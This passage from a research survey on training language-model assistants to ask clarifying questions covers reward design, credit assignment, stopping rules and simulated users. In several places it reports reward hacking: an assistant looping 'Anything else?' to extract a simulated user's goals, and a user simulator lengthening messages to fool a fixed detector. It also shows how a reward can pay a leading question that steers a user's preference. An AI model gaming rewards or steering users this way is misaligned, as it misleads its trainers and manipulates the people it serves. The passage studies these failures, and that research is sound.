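| None, but prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
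| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Online preference training | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The trained models also wrote less text per conversation. Their interactivity scores improved most: online preference training raised the score for document writing from 46 to 92 out of 100. This improvement is weaker evidence of better help than the scores in the table, because the reward included interactivity.

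Some of the new behaviour carried over to a different task. Wu and colleagues tested the coding-trained model on questions, some of them ambiguous, about short passages. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

### A critic that can see the hidden goal

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model, called a critic, to predict which turns lead to good results, which avoids simulating the rest of the conversation at every turn. The critic is given the hidden goal, which the assistant never sees, and is needed only during training.

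In Zhou and colleagues' main task, the assistant writes a Python function from a vague description. It can exchange up to ten messages with a simulated user who sees the correct code but describes it only in words. The function succeeds if it passes ten hidden tests. The researchers collected 15,000 such conversations and paired better ones with worse ones on the same task.

The critic gives each turn a score $A$, and its training raises the total for the better conversation above the total for the worse one by minimising

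$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_t A_t^{\text{better}} - \beta \sum_t A_t^{\text{worse}}\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the totals into a probability that the first conversation is better, and $\beta$ is a constant. Individual turns have no labels, so the critic must learn which turns tend to appear in successful conversations, given the correct code.

The assistant then writes 16 candidates for each turn, and the critic ranks them. Preference training makes candidates from the top half more likely relative to those from the bottom half. This stage needs no further conversations with the simulated user.

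A critic that knows the user's goal can still learn which questions help an assistant that doesn't, because it learns from that assistant's conversations. In the dinner example, a demonstrator who knew the user's diet rated a question about cutlery as highly as one about meat, because they would serve the right dish either way. Asking about cutlery didn't help the assistant, which didn't know the diet, so an accurate critic would give the question a low score.

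Suppose the candidates are the risotto, the stew, the question about meat and the question about cutlery. If the user is a vegetarian, an accurate critic ranks the risotto and the question about meat in the top half. If the user eats meat, the top half is the stew and the question about meat. Over many users, each dish is in the top half only half the time, while the question about meat is always there. The assistant therefore learns to ask about meat, even though the critic ranks the right dish first for every user.

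These are the success rates on new programming tasks, all with Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 28.2% |
| Preference training on whole conversations | 34.4% |
| Critic that can't see the correct code | 31.2% |
| Critic that can see the correct code | 40.4% |

The last result equals GPT-4o's score on the same tasks. Using a critic without the correct code gave worse results than using no critic, so scoring individual turns helped only when the critic had access to the code the user wanted.

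The critic also needs a lot of data. With 3,000 training examples, Zhou and colleagues' method did worse than preference training on whole conversations, and it did better only with more examples. The method also depends on averaging each turn's score over its tokens. When the researchers left out the averaging, the assistant's replies became shorter and shorter and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

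They also gave an ordinary language model the correct code and had it compare candidate turns. This helped only a little, because length and formatting easily skewed its comparisons. Judges did badly in *IntentRL* and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification*, perhaps for a similar reason, since both papers asked a model to rate the question itself. M R and colleagues' judge has an easier task because it only checks whether a description contains particular facts.

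### Does finer credit help?

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of spreading rewards over a conversation. They built eight simulated environments, with tasks such as planning a trip for a user with unstated preferences or guessing what the user is thinking of. Most of the environments reward the assistant as it makes progress during the conversation.

Qian and colleagues found that crediting each turn with only its own reward quickly made training collapse. In the guessing game, only the correct guess earns a reward, so a question that rules out half the possibilities gets no credit. Crediting each turn separately therefore discourages the questions that make the correct guess possible.

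They then varied two things. One was how to score a whole conversation: either add up its rewards, or give more weight to early ones by using

$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the reward at turn $j$ of $T$ and $\gamma$ is at most 1. With $\gamma = 0.8$, for example, a reward of 1 counts as 0.8 on the second turn and 0.33 on the sixth. The other was how to divide credit among turns. These are the average scores over all eight environments for two sizes of Qwen3:

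| Credit for each turn | Score for the conversation | 8B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Early rewards count more | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Includes later rewards | Early rewards count more | 0.554 | 0.490 |
| Own reward, with a minimum of 0.5 | Early rewards count more | 0.534 | 0.515 |
| Equal | Plain sum | 0.508 | 0.466 |

Giving more weight to early rewards raised the score by about 0.06 at both sizes. Dividing the credit unequally among turns never helped. Qian and colleagues conclude that the score for the whole conversation matters more than how it is divided among turns, but they also partly blame the formulas they used to divide it. The formula with a minimum gives an insightful question and an irrelevant one the same credit if neither earns an immediate reward. The formula that includes later rewards gives more credit to turns just before a success, even if the decisive question came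 much earlier.

All these models were first trained with supervised fine-tuning on conversations in which GPT-4o played both the user and the assistant. Models that skipped this step and went straight to reinforcement learning started lower and stopped improving early. This is consistent with the concern that an assistant can't be rewarded for asking good questions if it never asks any.

Zhao and colleagues did benefit from crediting turns separately, using information that Qian and colleagues' formulas lacked. With each reply, their simulated user also produces a private label for what the reply does. Confirming something, giving requested information or closing the conversation counts as +1 for the assistant's preceding turn. Asking what the assistant meant, challenging its proposal or changing the goal counts as −1, and a vague reply counts as 0. The algorithm compares these scores across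 conversations at the same turn and adds the result, with a weight of at most 0.5, to the advantage from the final outcome.

A control used the same simulated user and starting model but rewarded only the final outcome. Over nine customer service tests and three training runs each, the labels raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8B model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14B model. In a single-run test with the 8B model, assigning the labels at random or moving each one to a neighbouring turn removed the gain.

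Nearly all of the 14B model's 10-point average gain came from the two telecom tests, in which the user also has to do things on their own device. Its success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6% on one and from 50.6% to 82.7% on the other, but it got slightly worse on two of the three retail tests.

Li and colleagues' model also did better when it was rewarded for each question as well as for the final answer. They calculate the question and answer advantages separately before adding them, and a question's advantage applies only at the point where the model asked that question. They also cap the measured information gain so that one very revealing reply adds at most 0.6 to the reward, compared with 1 for a perfect final answer.

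The labels that Zhao and colleagues use can penalise an assistant for asking a good question. The question can make a user realise that they want something different, and the labels count that change of goal against the assistant. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a change of goal may have nothing to do with what the assistant just did.

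## How does a model learn when to stop asking?

An assistant that asks good questions still has to decide when to answer. It should keep asking as long as its best available question is worth more than the question costs the user, and answer as soon as

$$\max_q \text{value}(q) \le c.$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one question, and the value of each question depends on what the assistant has learned so far.

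In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's jacket game, where right and wrong answers score 1 and −1 and each question costs 0.1, suppose four jackets fit the customer's description and each question halves the list:

| Jackets left | Average score for guessing now | Value of the next question |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The assistant should ask two questions and then answer, which earns 0.8. A third question would cost another 0.1 and change nothing.

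Dong and colleagues apply this rule without any training. They compared it with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold, and it did at least as well as the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and cost. A trained assistant doesn't make this calculation while in use, so its training has to include an incentive to stop asking.

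### Free questions and expensive ones

A reward that depends only on the final result gives the assistant no reason to stop asking questions. An ideal assistant can ignore a useless reply, so another question can't lower its expected result, and even a tiny chance of learning something useful makes the question worth asking.

If the penalty for each question is too high, the assistant learns to answer without asking. In the dinner example, asking gains 0.4 in reward, so if each question subtracted 0.5, the assistant would do best to serve everyone the compromise dish.

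Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, tried several rewards in preliminary experiments and counted the questions that resulted:

| Reward for questions | Questions | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties for bad questions | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and a small bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

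The penalties removed nearly all the bad questions, but also 70% of the good ones. The bonus brought some of these back. The comparison doesn't include task success, so it doesn't show how many of the lost questions mattered.

### Charging for the user's effort

Sun and colleagues' full method is called PPP, for productivity, proactivity and personalization. It trains Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, on two kinds of task: finding the functions in a program that need to change to fix a bug, and answering difficult questions by searching a collection of web pages. A language model first makes each request vague, which cuts the software requests from an average of 194 words to 11. GPT-5-Nano simulates the user and has access to the original request.

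The total reward adds three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{questions}} + R_{\text{preferences}}.$$

The first part measures success at the task. For the second, the simulated user sorts each question by the effort of answering it. A question is low-effort if the original request contains the answer. It is medium-effort if the user has to think about it and then say they don't know, and the assistant receives a penalty of 0.1. It is high-effort if answering would require the user to do some work, such as reading the code, and the penalty is 0.5. If every question in the conversation is low-effort, the assistant receives a bonus of 0.05.

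The third part depends on how the user likes to be asked. Some simulated users want one question at a time, some answer questions only at the start, some answer only multiple-choice questions, and some want no questions at all. Following the preference earns 0.05, and most violations carry a penalty. The right number of questions therefore varies from user to user, even for the same task.

Unlike the stopping rule, PPP doesn't penalize every question, so it is less likely to discourage useful ones. But it also doesn't penalize easy questions about irrelevant details. The published formula also limits the reward to between 0 and 1, so if the assistant fails the task completely, bad questions can't lower its reward any further.

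These are the results on the software task with vague requests. The question score is the percentage of conversations that required little effort from the user. A wrong answer given without asking counts as high effort.

| Model | Task success (F1) | Question score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, untrained | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained on task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
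| PPP without the question reward | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| PPP | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

The model trained on task success alone located as many bugs as the model trained with PPP, so PPP's other two rewards mainly changed how the assistant treated the user. On the web task, the PPP model answered 26.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 25.5% for the model trained on task success alone and 18.2% for the untrained model.

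Averaged over both tasks and all three scores, PPP reached 62.0, compared with 45.3 for the untrained model and 40.4 for GPT-5. The comparison with GPT-5 favours PPP, which was trained on two of the three scores when GPT-5 was not. But PPP learned to tell vague requests from precise ones. It asked at least one question on every vague software request, up from half before training, and still asked questions on few of the precise ones.

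### A bonus for asking at the right time

Li and colleagues reward the decision to ask, using a dataset that labels each request as ambiguous or clear:

| | Asks at least once | Answers without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Suppose the assistant assigns probability $p$ to a request being ambiguous. Counting only this bonus, asking earns $0.6p - 0.3$ on average and answering earns $-0.3p$, so asking is better whenever $p$ is above one third. The threshold would be one half if a direct answer to a clear request also earned 0.3, but it earns nothing, so the bonus favours asking even in some cases where the request is probably clear.

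In a test on financial tables, their 7B model asked clarifying questions for 87.3% of the ambiguous requests and 26.0% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the requests in that dataset are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the conversations in which it asked a question began with a clear request. A 3B model asked less often, for 53.9% of the ambiguous requests and 17.9% of the clear ones. When the 7B model was trained without the bonus, it asked about ambiguous requests far less often.

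The bonus is the same for one question as for three, so it teaches the assistant when to start asking but not when to stop. It also requires a label for every request, and it rewards a question on every ambiguous request, even when the assistant couldn't use the reply.

### One model that can ask or answer

An assistant can't learn to stop if its training data contains only questions. STaR-GATE's assistant lost the ability to answer when the researchers left final answers out of the data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune a model on both questions and direct answers, then use their double-turn preferences to compare asking with answering directly. Their rule that ties go to the direct answer works like a very small penalty for asking, which discourages questions that don't improve the result but never outweighs a real improvement.

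After this training, the model asked about 56% to 61% of the search queries, depending on the base model. These are the F1 scores:

| Base model | Always answers | May ask or answer | Assistant turns used | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 24.3 | 1.56 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 29.1 | 1.57 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.1 | 24.6 | 1.61 | 33.9 |

A model that always asks uses two turns. The flexible model asked more than half as many questions as that model but got only 27% to 37% of the improvement. Some of this shortfall may come from training one model to do both jobs, because the results in the other two columns each come from a model specialised for the first turn.

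To test how well the model decided when to ask, Zhang and colleagues had the Llama 2 version choose at random between asking and answering, while keeping the share of direct answers at 44%. They counted a direct answer as the right choice if the query had only one meaning and the model's answer was correct. The trained model chose correctly 61.9% of the time, against 55.4% for random choices. Its F1 was 24.3, against 23.4, so it had learned only a little about when to answer.

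Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate model to decide when to ask. Its decisions agreed better with human labels of which queries were ambiguous (59.0% against 53.7%), but using them lowered F1 by 0.4 points, to 23.9. They attribute this to their own model not asking about an ambiguous query when it couldn't use the reply. That behavior follows the stopping rule, but such a small difference in F1 is weak evidence for it.

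### Stopping after several questions

Zhang and colleagues' model asks at most one question, so it never has to decide whether a second is worthwhile. Khebour and Krishnaswamy allow up to three questions in their game, and they know how many each request needs.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B asked clarifying questions on 51.9% of the clear requests and failed to ask on 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It scored 0.49 points per request, compared with 0.58 when told never to ask. Telling it to ask only when its confidence was below 0.6 raised the score to 0.65, but having it ask exactly one question every time scored higher, at 0.68.

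Fine-tuning on the program that asks until one jacket remains raised the score to 0.938. The resulting model asked about every ambiguous request and no clear one. This was easier than it sounds, because a clear request comes with a list of just one jacket. Requests that need several questions are a better test of stopping. The table shows how often each method answered after the right number of questions:

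| Training | Two questions needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 89.1% | 66.7% |
| Then GRPO | 70.2% | 35.0% |
| Then ArCHer, which scores each turn | 64.7% | 34.2% |
| Then BACE, which trains only the choice | 85.3% | 83.3% |

Two common kinds of reinforcement learning made the model worse at judging when to stop asking, even though the reward included the correct penalty for questions. In one of the five GRPO runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training conversations. The penalty can't explain this, since a second question that settles the matter gains a whole point and loses 0.1. A more likely reason is that only about 9% of the real training requests need more than one question, so the model gets little practice with them.

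BACE, Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged. At each turn, that model writes one question and one answer, and a small trained network picks between them with help from a program that tracks which jackets are still possible. More than 99% of the time, the network asks if more than one jacket remains and answers otherwise. BACE's overall score of 0.940 is barely higher than fine-tuning's, and the final column covers only 48 requests, some of which can't be resolved with three questions. No program can list the remaining possibilities as neatly for an open-ended request, such as help with a job interview.

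### Turn limits and impatient users

The simplest way to prevent endless questions is to limit the length of the conversation. *IntentRL* runs every conversation for a fixed number of turns, so its assistant never decides when to stop. A limit gives the assistant an incentive to choose its questions carefully, but not to finish early.

Real users set limits of their own and don't announce them. M R and colleagues imitate this with a simulated user whose patience $p$ is the number of questions they will answer before asking for the result. If the assistant may ask up to $B$ questions, then

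$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad b = 1, \ldots, B.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, every number from 1 to $B$ is equally likely. M R and colleagues choose $\alpha = 1.5$, which makes early departures rarer. For $B = 6$, the chance that the user answers at most three questions is $(3/6)^{1.5}$, or about 35%. The full distribution is:

| Questions answered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
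| Probability | 6.8% | 12.4% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 21.6% | 23.9% |

The average is about 4.1 questions, roughly two thirds of the maximum. With $\alpha = 1$ it would be 3.5. The program draws $p$ before the conversation starts, so a tedious question doesn't make the simulated user leave sooner, though it might make a real person do so.

M R and colleagues then let the assistant decide when to stop asking. Before each question, the same model read the conversation and chose whether to ask again, up to twice as many times as there were hidden details. With patient users, the assistant trained on patient users asked 1.9 fewer questions than there were hidden details, and the one trained on impatient users asked 4.8 fewer. Across both assistants and both kinds of user, the assistants recovered 7.2 to 13.3 percentage points fewer of the details than when they had to ask one question per detail. The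 difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions, so the assistants probably recovered fewer details mainly because they stopped too early.

Training hadn't prepared the assistants to decide when to stop asking, because they never chose how many questions to ask and no reward depended on a decision to stop. Practice with impatient users didn't help either. When the assistants could choose when to stop and the test users were impatient, the version trained on impatient users recovered 57.7% of the details, compared with 61.9% for the other version.

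The score in this test doesn't penalize questions, so every early stop looks like a mistake. But a user who cares little about the last few details might prefer the shorter conversation.

### How models balance accuracy and effort

In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, the benchmark from July 2026, each model questions a simulated user about an ambiguous request for up to five turns, then answers. It earns 1 if it identifies what the user meant. The benchmark subtracts from that score for every token the model writes and for mistakes such as asking an irrelevant question or asking again when the meaning is already clear.

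The benchmark then compares this reward with that of a planner, a program that has a list of the possible meanings and of the facts that would tell them apart. The difference is called regret:

$$\text{regret} = \text{planner's reward} - \text{model's reward}.$$

These are some of the results on factual questions with cooperative users:

| Model | Correct meaning found | Questioning turns | Reward | Regret |
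|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 5.23 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were equally accurate, but Scout took almost twice as many turns and earned a third less reward. Even the two best models earned much less than the planner, whose reward was close to 1. On average, Gemini failed to achieve 56% of the planner's gain over answering immediately.

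K2-Think V2 earned a very low reward because it asked too many questions and its turns were wordy, each costing about eleven times as much as one of Gemini's. The related model K2-V2 almost never asked anything and found the right meaning only 39% of the time.

The balance also depends on the user. When the simulated user sometimes gave contradictory replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash increased from 1.07 turns to 2.33, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 67%. Llama 4 Maverick increased from 1.63 turns to 2.47, and its accuracy stayed at about 77%.

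## Where do simulated users mislead the training?

An assistant learns whatever earns it reward from the simulated user. Sometimes it learns to exploit a flaw in the simulated user's instructions. In other cases the instructions work as intended but the simulated user doesn't behave like a person, so the assistant learns habits that don't suit real users. Exploitation usually looks odd in the transcripts. Unrealistic behaviour is harder to spot because each conversation can look sensible, and the difference appears only in a comparison with real people.

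### Learning to ask "Anything else?"

In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, the assistant learned to exploit its cooperative simulated user by repeatedly asking "Anything else?", because the user responded by revealing the next part of its goal. The conversations turned into unnatural loops. The paper gives no figure for how often this happened.

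Asking a simulated user "Anything else?" can reveal more than asking a precise question. Suppose a precise question reveals something new seven times in ten, and otherwise asks about something the user has no view on or has already mentioned. "Anything else?" reveals something new every time until the user's list of hidden goals runs out, and the model can ask it without understanding the task.

The researchers then trained the assistant with a stricter simulated user. This user answers a vague question with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks the assistant to be more specific. Asking "Anything else?" therefore gets roughly no reward, so a precise question is the better choice. If the assistant outputs the placeholder text from its own instructions, the simulated user replies "Who are you talking to?", which suggests that the assistant sometimes did that too.

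The evidence that this worked is indirect. The final tests used the cooperative simulated user, with whom the trick would still have helped, yet the trained assistant asked only 1.3 questions per task. But the paper doesn't report test results for an assistant trained with the cooperative user, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The strict prompt also makes the simulated user say it has nothing more to tell when it does. This assistant trains on one question at a time, and its training never includes what follows that reply. If an assistant were trained on whole conversations, the same rule could teach it to keep questioning users who say they have finished.

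### How much does one answer give away?

M R and colleagues checked whether their assistants had exploited the simulated user in a similar way. For each trained assistant, they had a judge read 667 of the simulated user's answers, taken from tests in which a patient user answered one question per hidden detail. Each answer was supposed to contain at most one hidden detail, and only if the assistant had asked for it.

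| | Assistant trained with patient users | Assistant trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hidden details in each answer | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Answers that revealed more than one | 31% | 20% |
| Details the assistant asked for specifically | 18% | 15% |
| Details the assistant asked for by topic | 81% | 83% |
| Details the simulated user volunteered | 1% | 3% |
| Answers that deflected the question | 5% | 15% |
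| Answers that stated no preference | 15% | 17% |

The simulated user volunteered almost nothing, so neither assistant had found a question that worked like "Anything else?". But nearly a third of its answers to the first assistant broke the one-detail rule. Most details came out in reply to questions that named a topic but not the property. For example, when asked what is on the sign in the road sign picture, the user might mention both the horse and buggy and the direction they face. An assistant that can get two details from one question has less need to choose between them, which is the skill the rule was meant to teach.

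This probably does less harm than the "Anything else?" loop, because people also tend to mention several things at once when they describe a picture. But the audit leaves out the untrained assistant, so it can't show whether training made these generous answers more common. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also served as both the simulated user and the judge, so the judge may have repeated the user's misreadings.

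### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports running the customer service benchmark τ-bench with people in place of the simulated user. The 451 participants covered 165 airline and retail tasks. Each participant read a description of a customer's goal, then played that customer in a chat with an assistant built on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, so the results show how much people differ. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same assistant.

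To compare a simulator with people, they measure how often each shows a certain behaviour. If the simulator's rate is $M$ and the human rate is $H$, the score is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity score of 48. The researchers average these scores within four areas: style, the amount of information in each message, clarification, and reactions to errors. They then combine the four averages with two more scores, which measure how closely the assistant's success rates with the simulator match those with people and how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's ratings.

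On the resulting scale from 0 to 100, the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 and GPT-4o scored 71.2. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at playing users. These are some of the differences for GPT-4o:

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
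| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The counts are approximate because they rely on word lists and text patterns. The success rates, which don't depend on word lists, also differed. The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode".

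In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) looked at whether simulation is equally accurate for different tasks and different people. They ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both assistant and user, then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. People from nine groups tried four of these tasks each, with GPT-4o as the assistant. Eight groups had about 40 people and one had 22. Six groups were Americans, divided by age and by whether they spoke Standard American English or African American Vernacular English. The other three were young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

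For the Americans, success rates with people and with simulated users differed by 15.1 percentage points on average. Tasks that always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Chance may explain part of the gap on the hardest tasks, because they were chosen for failing five times in a row, and bad luck probably contributed to those failures along with difficulty. Chance is a weaker explanation for the gap on the 60% tasks, although there were only three of them.

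The simulation was also less accurate for some people than for others. Its average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The assistant succeeded less often with AAVE speakers than with SAE speakers (39.4% against 50.6%), and the gap was wider among people aged 55 and over (33.4% against 52.1%). An assistant trained with such simulated users would get less relevant practice for some groups of customers than for others.

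Both studies found that simulated users are too polite. In Seshadri and colleagues' data, 39.2% of simulated messages contained a polite expression, compared with 19.9% of human messages. Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated and human messages had similar numbers of words, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost never wrote a short message. Both findings can be true if people write a mixture of very short and long messages while GPT-4o writes medium-length ones.

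An assistant's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. GPT-4o's success rate on all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A gain of a few points in simulation can therefore be smaller than the effect of changing the simulated user.

### Which questions pay off with the wrong user

Neither of these studies trained an assistant, so they don't show how the differences affect training. But the value of a question depends on how the user responds, which gives some idea of what to expect.

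Simulated users who always answer make asking look safer than it is, because the assistant never learns that users may leave or ignore the question. In the dinner example, the compromise dish scores 0.6 and asking first scores 0.9 after the penalty. If some users leave as soon as the assistant asks, and get no dinner, the average score for asking falls to 0.9 minus the share who leave, which is worse than the compromise if more than 30% leave. If users stay but ignore the question, the assistant can still serve them the compromise, so asking scores higher on average as long as fewer than three quarters of users do this.

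Simulated users can hide an assistant's bad questions by showing too little frustration. When something went wrong in Zhou and colleagues' study, people sometimes complained that the situation was ridiculous and demanded that the assistant waive a fee. Simulated users more often tried another approach, such as offering an email address after some other detail hadn't worked. This helps the assistant recover, so a confusing question can receive as much reward as a clear one. The assistant also gets less practice at recognising when a customer is fed up.

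When simulated users give tidy replies, training favours questions that ask for exact data. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification*, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers. Asking her to confirm the exchange earns a reward of −0.05, while asking how she wants to pay earns 0.65, because the simulated customer recites the full reference number of her gift card. A real customer might just say "my gift card", which would leave the text of the goal much less predictable than the full number does, so the question would earn a smaller reward.

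Simulated users also tend to reveal too much in their first message. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, split users' goals into separate pieces of information and tracked when each piece came out. In real chats, the first message contained 56% of the pieces on average, compared with 70–77% when GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user. The assistant therefore has less to ask about if the simulated user writes its own opening request. M R and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the request in advance.

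Simulated users' cooperation makes asking questions look more worthwhile than it is with real people, while their long opening messages make questions look unnecessary. Because these distortions have opposing effects, it is hard to predict whether an assistant trained with a given simulated user will ask real people too many questions or too few.

### Users whose goals aren't settled

People in both τ-bench studies had their goals in front of them in writing. Even so, they often failed to get them across. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, matched for difficulty, and decided who had caused each failure:

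| Cause of failure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| The assistant | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Something else | 2.2% | 8.9% |

The researchers attributed the human failures to ambiguity, misunderstanding and following only part of the instructions. An assistant can prevent some of these by asking simpler questions or checking that it has understood the reply. Training with a simulated user that follows its instructions precisely gives it less incentive to learn this. The sample is small and the researchers judged the causes themselves, but the difference is large.

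Customers who come with their own problems may be harder still, since they may not know what they want or may change their minds. Few studies directly test how this affects training. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* shows that assistants lose track of users' goals when the user's intent changes at every turn, but it studies existing assistants rather than the effects on training. *Mind2Dialogue* trains with users whose state changes, but the assistant copies a model that can see that state, so the training doesn't test whether asking questions helps the assistant keep up with the changes.

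A user who forms a preference while answering raises a further problem, because the question may influence the preference. The reward in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification* compares the probability of the goal $G$ before and after question $q$ and reply $y$, given the earlier conversation $x$. Leaving out the division by length, Bayes' rule splits it into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(G \mid x, q, y)}{P(G \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(y \mid G, x, q)}{P(y \mid x, q)} + \log\frac{P(G \mid x, q)}{P(G \mid x)}.$$

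The paper's derivation drops the last term because it assumes the user's intent exists before the assistant asks, so the question alone can't make any goal more likely. The rest of the expression measures how well the reply distinguishes this goal from others.

Suppose instead that a user has no preference between risotto and stew until the assistant raises the subject. A neutral question leads half of such users to choose risotto. A leading question ("You'd like the risotto, wouldn't you?") leads nine in ten to choose it. For a user who ends up wanting risotto, these are the two parts of the reward, using natural logarithms:

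| Question | From the reply | From the question's influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Leading | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The total reward is the same whether the assistant found out what the user wanted or decided it for them. Training with fixed goals never exposes this weakness, because a leading question can't change what a simulated user wants. M R and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their study with real people, which also used a fixed target. They say that delegation often involves preferences that change and decisions that users would rather leave to the assistant.

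### Making simulated users more like people

One remedy is to tell a role-playing simulator, a general assistant model instructed to act as a user, to behave more like a person. Seshadri and colleagues found that instructing the simulator to limit its politeness narrowed the gap for some of the groups that simulation had represented worst. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a broader prompt, based on all the differences they had found, and tested it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours moved closer to people's, but correcting them apparently made others worse, since the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the average error in success rates rose from 18 to 29 percentage points.

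Giving the simulator a profile of a particular user may help more. According to Zhou and colleagues, Yao Dou and colleagues (2025) found that simulators with profiles agreed better with human evaluations. Both this finding and the results of the prompt changes are about how closely simulators resemble people, and neither comes from training an assistant.

Another option is a fitted simulator, a model trained on what real people wrote to assistants. The best-known example is UserLM-8B, from *Flipping the Dialogue*. It scored only 62.0 in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, below GPT-4o. It gave nearly twice as many identifiers per message as people did (4.8 against 2.6), expressed certainty in more of its messages (10.6% against 1.0%), and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. UserLM-8B was trained on ordinary chats, which are unlike a long list of customer instructions.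 The result shows that it simulates τ-bench customers poorly, but not that real messages make bad training data.

#### Meeting an unfamiliar assistant

An assistant keeps changing during training, so a simulated user that learned from chats with a helpful assistant may have to respond to strange questions from one that is still learning. To test how simulated users handle this, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with a recommender. About a fifth of the tasks used a deliberately bad version, which misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant details and searched the catalogue poorly. People reported more frustration with it (0.16 against 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 against 0.38).

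The researchers gave two simulators data only from the good recommender, then had them talk to the bad one. One was a fine-tuned version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other looked up three similar human conversations at each turn and used them as examples. Both expressed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. A simulator with only a prompt adapted less realistically.

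None of the simulators could pass for a person, however. A classifier trained to tell human conversations from simulated ones was right 99% of the time, and even a simple one that only counted words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. Meshi and colleagues tested only how closely the simulators resembled people, not how realistic a simulator must be for training or whether a more realistic one produces a better assistant.

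#### Staying on task

Role-playing simulators tend to convey the whole goal in unnatural language, while fitted simulators sound more natural but tend to drift off topic. Gul and colleagues try to combine the strengths of both in UserLM-2.0. They start with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, then apply reinforcement learning with rewards for conveying the goal, ending the conversation at the right time and sounding human. A separate detector supplies the last reward by classifying messages as simulated or real.

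When the detector stayed fixed, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to fool it by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns. The researchers therefore retrain the detector every 25 steps on fresh examples. They count a finished conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the goal, ends properly, avoids basic faults such as copying out the goal, and fools at least one of three detectors.

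| Who plays the user | Share of the goal conveyed | Fools at least one detector | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
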